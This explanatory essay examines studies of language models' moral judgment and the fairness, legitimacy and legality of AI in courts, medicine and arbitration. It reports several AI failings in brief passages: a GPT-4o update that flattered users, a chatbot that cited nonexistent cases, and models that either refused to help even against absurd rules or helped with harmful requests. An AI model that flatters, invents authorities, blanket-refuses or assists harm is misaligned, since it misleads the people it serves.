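Jiang and colleagues also saw Delphi as carrying out only part of a method proposed by the philosopher John Rawls. In that method, people sometimes revise a moral theory to fit common sense, and sometimes give up a common belief because it conflicts with justice. Delphi learned common sense from the crowd but had no principles of justice to correct it.

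### Why high ratings are weak evidence

Later language models gave better moral answers without a special bank of judgments. In a modified moral Turing test by Aharoni and colleagues (2024), people compared moral reasoning by a machine and by humans without knowing which was which, and they preferred the machine's. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*, and found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct" than the column's (quoted in Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, *Crocodile Tears*).

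Neither result shows that the machine was right. The raters had no answer key, so they could only say which answer seemed better to them. A long, fluent answer can seem better than a short one that makes the same point. Raters also tend to prefer answers that match their own views, including any prejudices they share. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, so high ratings may mostly show that this training worked.

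### When the relevant facts are hard to find

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) also used ratings, but rated moral skills separately. In the first experiment, six language models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 short moral cases from published research. The researchers compared the models' responses with the best human response to each case, rather than a typical one.

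Another 590 people compared pairs of responses without knowing who or what had written them. They chose which response was better at identifying the morally relevant facts, weighing those facts, giving reasons, reaching a clear conclusion and noticing missing information. No model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any of these skills, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded language and with the relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. They also added responses from professional philosophers. The table shows the estimated chance that a rater would prefer a model's response to the non-expert's when judging how well each identified the relevant facts.

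| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Three models were now worse than non-experts at identifying the relevant facts, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing them. The models still gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as the non-experts did, and Gemini was better than them at noticing missing information.

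The philosophers did no better than non-experts on any of the five skills. This may be because training in moral philosophy doesn't help much with everyday problems, or because the raters, who were members of the public, didn't recognize philosophical skill.

The differences in the table are modest, and irrelevant details may not explain all of the reversal, because the models could have seen the published cases, but not the new ones, during training. A model used in a court or hospital would face both difficulties, since the cases there are new and the files are full of irrelevant details.

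Suppose the file on a prisoner's late appeal is 100 pages long, and the only sign that the prison held up his mail is a log on page 83. A model that receives the whole file has to notice the delay and then decide how much it matters. A short summary that mentions the delay leaves only the second task. A medical record may likewise mention only once, in a nurse's note, that a patient has nobody at home to call for help. A clerk or nurse who summarizes the file for the model makes part of the moral decision by choosing which details to include.

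In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations of moral ability in language models. Only one required models to find the relevant details in raw information, and only three tested whether models could tell when they needed to know more.

### Moral performance and moral competence

A model can give a good answer for a bad reason. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to give morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which requires giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Suppose a prompt describes two patients, beginning with the sicker one, and two models both recommend treating her first. One model chooses her because she is sicker, and the other because the case resembles a textbook example in which the first patient mentioned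 was the right choice. The models would give different answers if the prompt described the patients in the reverse order.

Models do sometimes change their answers for reasons like this. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, interviewed the philosopher Joshua May, one of the paper's authors. Its article describes a case in which models gave different and even opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which changing the order or labels of the answer options affected the results.

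Haas and colleagues propose several tests of competence:

- Researchers should write unfamiliar cases, because models have already read the standard ones and the commentary on them. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a very unusual family relationship.
- They should repeat each case with different wording and in different formats.
- They should change one fact at a time and check that only morally relevant changes affect the answer. Lying to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Tuesday.

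They also want tests for different cultures, since a good answer in one may not be good in another. May doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

These tests are better evidence than ratings, because a model that relies on superficial patterns should eventually fail them. Someone still has to decide which facts are morally relevant. It is easy to rule out the day of the week, but much harder to decide whether a kidney patient's past drinking should count.

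### Newer models

Kilov and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. A follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 short cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then did so again after the researchers added irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an unrelated chat.

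Software then scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 for identical meaning. The average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A much smaller, older model sometimes scored no higher than the lists from unrelated cases, so the method can detect at least large failures.

A model with a high average score could still overlook an important feature. Suppose it lists ten features, and each has a match in the second list with a score of 0.86. If the added details make the model overlook one feature, its closest match might score only 0.61. The average would fall only to 0.835, even if the missing feature should have decided the case. The researchers also acknowledge that stable answers can be wrong, and that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time. They did not compare the models with people,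 and their cases were much shorter than a court file.

Shaw and colleagues found that an irrelevant story can strongly affect a small model's moral choices. They showed models a short story, for example about a bad smell, before a simple choice such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories reduced how often Llama 3.2 3B chose the moral action by more than 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1, a more capable model, showed no significant change when it judged other people's behavior.

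Newer models also seem to know most of the considerations that philosophers think are important. For a test called MoReBench, philosophers listed the points that a good answer to each dilemma should cover, and strong models scored only about 60 to 75 percent. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that a good answer need not mention everything its author knows. When they asked three leading models to write such lists themselves, the models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points.

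Four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 percent, which suggests that listing considerations is fairly easy. Deciding which matters most in a particular case is harder, and the lists don't test it well. Zhu and Lazar used language models to rewrite 44 percent of the philosophers' points in more general terms, which raised the average score for the original answers from 71 to 89 percent. Some of the original points were probably too narrow, but general points are also easier to satisfy.

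In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote both studies by Kilov and colleagues and the one with Zhu, says that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying the relevant features of written cases. The published experiments don't quite support this. Philosophers took part only in the second experiment, where no model did significantly better than non-experts at this task, and the larger follow-up had no human participants. The newer results do suggest that irrelevant details are a much smaller problem for models than they were in early 2025.

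### The argument that advanced AI would judge better

Even if today's models have weaknesses, later ones may not. A general argument for superhuman moral judgment goes like this:

1. Moral decisions depend on facts, and advanced AI will know more facts than people do.
2. It will be more consistent.
3. It will be less self-interested.
4. It will reason better.
5. A decision maker with these four advantages makes better moral decisions.
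6. Advanced AI will therefore make better moral decisions than people.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) similarly argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and expects it to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed.

The claim about knowledge is the easiest to accept. No doctor can read every study of how former heavy drinkers do after a transplant, but a machine might. Such facts can settle part of a moral dispute, but not how many needless hospital visits are worth accepting to catch one more emergency. A machine may also lack facts that nobody wrote down, such as a patient's fears.

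Lazar's team also tested whether models' preferences were consistent with one another. For example, a model that prefers a policy that saves ten lives to a new park in 60 percent of trials should prefer a policy that saves 100 lives to the park at least as often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent on this kind of test, compared with 10 percent for a model that had not been trained to act as an assistant. Future models will probably do better, but even a perfectly consistent model can repeat an error shared by everyone it learned from, or give some people's interests no weight.

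Bail judges may jail low-risk defendants to protect their own careers. A machine has no career to protect, but its training can bias it in other ways. Hubbard and colleagues describe how OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, a tendency that would keep a model from judging impartially.

A model's behavior may also reflect its developer's priorities. Lazar's team asked models to help people get around rules, some reasonable and others unjust or absurd. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate for both kinds of rules. Grok also distinguished little between them, but it tended to help, even with many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were better at telling good rules from bad ones. Lazar thinks the differences come from how companies train their models, not from what the models can understand. A court that used one of these models could adopt a company's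 attitude to authority without knowing it.

Better reasoning matters most for the ambitious claim that a machine could be right where most people are wrong. Bentham's Bulldog points out that past societies made terrible moral errors and that it would be surprising if ours were the first to avoid them. A better reasoner might find such errors by noticing conflicts among our beliefs, as opponents of slavery did when they compared it with the belief that all people are equal.

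Two perfect reasoners could still disagree if they started from different values. In allocating kidneys, one who cared most about the number of people saved might choose five patients over four younger ones with small children, while one who cared most about years of life and dependents might choose the four. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if there are objective moral truths, an AI that is good enough at philosophy will find them. If there are none, it should look for a compromise among the views people would hold after careful reflection. That compromise would still depend on how the AI combined those views, and in the heart survey, different ways of combining people's values could favor different policies.

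Good reasoning also includes recognizing when the reasons on each side are about equally strong. Hubbard and colleagues asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to imagine running a company that could afford either safer working conditions or less pollution, but not both. People facing such choices tend to split about evenly. The models rated these choices as difficult but were more certain than people about what to do.

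### Does ability bring good motives?

The fifth step of the argument assumes that a decision maker who understands what is right will also do it. People don't always do so. A successful fraudster, for example, may understand his victims' feelings and rights very well. Snoswell and colleagues report that a language model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them.

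The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could be far more virtuous than people because its designers can aim for virtue, whereas evolution did not select for it. This shows that a virtuous AI may be possible, but not that greater ability will produce one. The blogger accepts that people should have strong evidence that an AI has no hidden motives before they trust it with more important decisions. It should also have stable preferences, be willing to change its mind for good reasons and have done well at less important decisions.

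Ability still matters because, as Lazar points out, no list of instructions can cover every situation, so even a well-meaning system needs moral understanding to handle the rest. He and his colleagues also think developers could use what models already understand to train them to behave better. Greater ability should therefore improve the decisions of a system with good aims, but it makes a system with bad aims more dangerous.

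### How could people check a judgment better than their own?

People would also need to tell a machine with superior judgment from one that only sounds wise. They could ask another language model to assess it, but they would first have to know that the second model had good judgment. In their follow-up, Kilov and colleagues compare this approach to having students mark each other's homework.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. Once people are confident that it is, they would ask the AI which moral claims are true. Philosophers could confirm that it does well on questions they understand, but their approval would be weaker evidence on questions beyond their ability, where a superhuman judge would be most useful. Asking the AI also assumes that it will answer honestly.

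People can't settle a moral argument by checking each step, as they would a proof, because steps that all seem plausible can lead to a conclusion that almost everyone finds monstrous. They then have to either accept the conclusion or reject one of the steps, and they can't make that choice by logic alone.

They can still check parts of a moral judgment. Suppose a model advises a transplant center to ignore patients' past drinking, although most of the public wants it to count. The model gives three reasons:

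- Recovered drinkers keep their new kidneys as long as other patients do.
- People who want to penalize drinking would not penalize someone who damaged their kidneys through a dangerous sport.
- Medicine should not consider what patients deserve.

Doctors can check the claim about recovered drinkers against transplant records. Researchers can ask members of the public whether they would treat the athlete differently and, if so, whether they can defend that. No test can settle whether it should matter what patients deserve, but people can see that the advice depends on the answer. They could then accept a conclusion they would not have reached themselves, knowing which part of it is a value judgment.

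Tests that change only irrelevant facts can also reveal bad judgment, even when nobody knows the right answer. A good track record is evidence of good judgment, but only for the kind of decision it covers. Ten years of accurate bail predictions would be weak evidence that a machine weighs liberty against safety correctly.

If a machine's reasons are too complex for anyone to assess, people can only trust it or ignore it. Liberals hold that the state must justify its actions in terms that the people affected could not reasonably reject, and Lazar suggests holding very powerful AI to the same standard. By that standard, a court should not keep someone in prison for reasons no one can understand, even if the machine that produced them is usually right.

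## Whether people accept, and the law allows, a machine's decision

A machine could make better decisions than a judge and still have no right to make them. Three questions are separate: whether people like the outcome, whether they think the procedure was fair, and whether the decision maker had the authority to decide. If a judge frees a defendant by tossing a coin, the defendant may be delighted, but the procedure was unfair. A neighbor who hears both sides before locking up a thief may be fair and reach the right result, but has no authority to jail anyone.

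Surveys can show what people think of outcomes and procedures. Authority depends on the law, and on arguments about who ought to decide.

### Do people want machines to make moral decisions?

Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) reports nine studies in which participants disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Dinerstein's *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines* describes two of the cases: an operation that could correct paralysis but carried a 5 percent risk of death, and a drone attack that would injure or kill civilians.

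People objected to machines making moral decisions even when the decisions turned out well. This objection was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to giving advice, making it seem more able to feel, and making it seem more expert. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

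Most people had never used a language model in 2018. More recent evidence suggests that people can like a machine's work when they don't know a machine produced it. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, describes experiments by Schneiders and colleagues with 288 people. Participants were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know who had written it. When they knew, there was no significant difference.

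People can like advice even when it is bad. Sargeant also describes a study in which 15 US adults asked a chatbot for help with a fictional eviction notice. Their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, although it cited court cases that didn't exist and referred people to organizations that couldn't help them. The participants did not notice these errors.

### The fairness gap between human and AI judges

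Research in legal psychology suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. If they think a machine's procedure is unfair, they may stop cooperating even if its decisions are accurate.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this with 1,710 people in the United States. Each read a story about John Smith, who was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail on a marijuana charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether it was possible to follow how the decision was reached. When an algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

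Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

| Change in the story | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Effect on fairness rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow how the decision was reached | +0.31 | +0.30 |

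The gap between human and algorithm was therefore about half a point. The researchers found no evidence that it was larger when ten years in prison were at stake than in a dispute over a $2,500 camera. A hearing also raised the algorithm's rating about as much as the human's, so participants saw some point in talking to a computer.

In the second experiment, an algorithm with a hearing and an understandable decision seemed about as fair as a human judge with neither, but less fair than a human judge with both. This could matter where human judges now decide cases on paper and explain little.

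Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap in the bail story each belief explained. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29 percent, and doubts about its thoroughness for 27 percent. Doubts that it understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and doubts that John felt he could make his case for 2 percent. The stories had described both decision makers as highly accurate, but participants evidently believed this less about the algorithm.

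If these estimates are right, proof of a machine's accuracy could shrink the gap. But the estimates rest on strong assumptions that the experiment could not test, and participants only read about John rather than being in his position. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges only compute, so they can't reproduce the feeling of having one's argument heard. A real defendant may care about that feeling more than a survey participant does.

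### When a human has the last word

In later experiments, reported in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), people again rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, but rated decisions made by a human and an AI together much like human decisions. This suggests that human involvement can remove the gap.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Among white and conservative participants, the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, and kept the final say. The gap only narrowed among Black liberals.

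The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token human review makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A court could satisfy most of the public by having a judge glance at each recommendation and sign it. Even real review may not help, because most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm made worse decisions than it would have.

British evidence is less favorable to AI assistance. Sargeant describes two experiments by Tomlinson and colleagues on tribunals that hear welfare benefit appeals. The participants were members of the public who read descriptions, not people with cases before a tribunal. In the first experiment, with 1,186 people, 58 percent agreed that the normal process ensured fairness, compared with 22 percent when AI summarized the case documents for the judge. In the second, with 1,242 people, 23 percent agreed when the process was normal and 15 percent when AI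 recorded and summarized the hearing.

The results may differ because a recommendation gives the judge something extra to consider, while a summary may replace reading what the parties wrote. Respondents often saw the British tools as shortcuts that didn't fit a judge's role.

People's views of AI may also depend on what they think of their courts. Sargeant reports that 2,246 people in Kenya saw decisions as equally legitimate whether a human or an AI clerk had supplied the legal analysis. In Germany, members of the public became more willing to accept AI in sentencing after learning how unequal sentences are, while judges, who already knew this, did not. People who distrust human judges may be less reassured by a judge's signature, which could explain why the gap persisted among Black liberals.

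### What the Nuffield review found missing

Sargeant identified 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system, of which 27 were in live use. Most help staff with tasks such as transcribing, searching and summarizing. Only seven had a public evaluation, and one more was in progress. The other 37 had no public evaluation, though their owners may have tested some privately. The government led three of the seven evaluations and had developed the tools they covered.

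No UK study had examined what happened to people whose cases AI helped to process. The Home Office tested two tools for officials who decide asylum claims, one that summarizes interviews and one that searches for information about applicants' home countries. The tools gave inaccurate output in about 9 percent of cases, but the pilot was too small to show whether errors affected some groups more than others. If a summary leaves out a threat to an applicant's life, an official who relies on it could reject a valid claim.

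An Australian tool that sends requests for free legal help to the right team shows why results for each group matter. It was less accurate for older people, even in the areas of law where it generally worked best, and an overall score would have hidden this.

Sargeant also found no evaluation that tested whether human oversight worked for a UK tool in use. British policy treats oversight as the main safeguard, and the experiments on human-washing suggest that the public would not notice if oversight failed.

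### Does a machine act on the reasons it gives?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that judges must decide on the basis of reasons, and that an AI judge can't do this even if it never makes a mistake.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. The Martian takes over the judge's job and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can truthfully answer only that the particles were arranged so that a judge would have written this order. That explains the prediction but gives Tom no reason to pay. He thinks AI is in the same position because it relies on statistical correlations, such as patterns of words in legal texts. The reasons it writes may be excellent, but they are not why it reached its decision.

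The legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view, that an AI judge only needs to offer persuasive reasons for its decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that in hard cases several decisions may be defensible, and the court's choice is right partly because the court reached it by a legitimate process. A human could reconsider every case from the beginning, but that would make the machine redundant.

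A stronger reply is that a machine that relies on correlations may still be able to weigh reasons. Human reasoning depends on brain cells that cannot understand law, yet Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that people reason at a higher level. He denies that algorithms do, but that is the point in dispute.

Researchers can partly test whether a machine's stated reasons are its real ones by changing one fact at a time, as in the proposed tests of moral competence. If a machine's stated reason for accepting a late appeal is that the prison held up the mail, but it still accepts the appeal when the mail arrived on time, the delay was not its real reason. If its decisions follow its stated reasons through hundreds of such changes, it becomes harder to argue that those reasons played no part in the decisions.

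Human judges might fail this test too. In the war crimes experiment, they responded to sympathetic details that had little to do with the legal question. Sargeant also describes a study of courts in Shenzhen, China, where a judge makes an initial decision, a language model drafts the reasoning and the judge revises it. The published reasons may therefore not be the ones that led the judge to the decision.

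### Who answers for a mistake?

If a machine wrongly keeps someone in jail, nobody can discipline it or vote it out. The court can blame the developer, the developer can blame the court for misusing the tool, and the judge can blame the machine's score.

A legislature can decide in advance who is responsible for a machine's decisions. It could require a named official to approve the tool, publish its error rates and answer for its failures. It could also give everyone affected a right of appeal to a human. Human accountability also has limits, because fear of blame can make judges too harsh.

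A machine can also be easier to check. A court can run the same case through software thousands of times, changing only the defendant's race, which nobody can reliably do with a judge. But outsiders can check the software only if they have access to it. In Sargeant's survey, the AI model used was not disclosed for 26 of the 45 tools.

Judges must also follow the law, which limits whose values they may apply. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim argue in *Human Realignment* (2025) that democratically legitimate bodies should make value choices, not the designers of language models. They gave three OpenAI models 41 moral dilemmas, many about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The models were more willing than people to choose the option that saved the most lives.

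The researchers then told the models that nobody may trade one life for others. GPT-4 essentially did not follow this instruction. The newer o3-mini did, but it did not balance the two principles when told to. This matters in Germany, for instance, where the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. An adviser that always favored saving more lives would push officials toward something their constitution forbids. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a court would need to test that before relying on one.

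### The value of being judged or cared for by a person

Some philosophers think a human decision has value even when a machine would have made the same one. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a person facing life in prison, or the loss of coverage for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who understands what it will mean for their life. In Susienka's view, leaving the decision to a machine fails to respect the person's dignity, even if every expert agrees with the result. Susienka thinks it also harms the judges and doctors who hand over the decision, because they give up a responsibility and may lose the ability to exercise it. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

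The strongest reply is that worse human decisions harm people. In the New York simulation, following the algorithm would have let judges jail far fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. If that result is even roughly right, leaving the decision to humans would mean jailing thousands of people unnecessarily. Someone who lost a job because they were jailed unnecessarily might not feel that the judge had respected their dignity. Similarly, a patient with a torn aorta has more reason to want an accurate triage decision than one made by a human.

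Many human decisions also have little of what Susienka values. The bail judges, for example, usually made up their minds before the hearing began.

The two sides can partly agree. A judge could consult an accurate machine, listen to the defendant, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. This would keep most of what Susienka wants, but the judge would sometimes have to choose between a better prediction and their own view. How much accuracy to give up for a human decision is a value judgment, and it should depend on how much more accurate the machine is. A right to a human judge is much harder to defend if the machine would prevent one wrongful detention in every 10 cases than if it would prevent one in every 10,000.

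Letting each person choose between a human and a machine would work better in medicine than in criminal courts. A patient who prefers a doctor's less accurate judgment bears most of the risk. If a defendant could choose whichever decision maker was more likely to release him, a mistake might harm other people.

### What the law allows

US courts have considered whether a judge may use a risk score, which is a narrower question than whether a machine may replace the judge. The leading case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and cited a COMPAS report that rated him high-risk. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the formula considered his gender and was secret, so he could not challenge it.

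The court ruled against him because the judge had relied on other, independent factors, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. The court allowed judges to consider the scores only within limits. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices warned that judges who don't understand the tool's limitations could violate due process in future cases. They also noted concerns about race and that Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

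The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. High-risk systems are allowed but must meet strict requirements. These requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as courts.

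In the UK, the government is expanding AI in courts, while senior judges insist that humans still make the final decision. In February 2026, the justice secretary, David Lammy, announced more use of AI to transcribe speech, summarize judgments and schedule cases. A tax judge had already confirmed in a published decision that he used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize the parties' documents, though he made all the judgments himself. In Tomlinson and colleagues' first experiment, using AI to summarize documents made the tribunal process seem much less fair.

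Similar rules can hide differences between countries. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compare courts in the United States, the UK, Australia and China, and argue that shared terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" mean very different things in practice.

### Arbitration by consent

A machine has a better claim to authority in arbitration, because the parties agree to let a private decision maker settle their dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews its work. Two building firms might reasonably accept a somewhat less accurate decision if it came in days and cost much less.

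Consent means less when one side has no real choice. In the camera story, John had to use arbitration because the retailer's terms required it, and people rated the algorithm as less fair than a human arbitrator. A company that writes the contract and picks the machine could choose one that tends to favor companies. The customer's agreement gives the machine real authority only if the customer knew a machine would decide and could have chosen a human without giving up the purchase. The EU's high-risk rules also cover AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration, so consent doesn't remove the need for safeguards.
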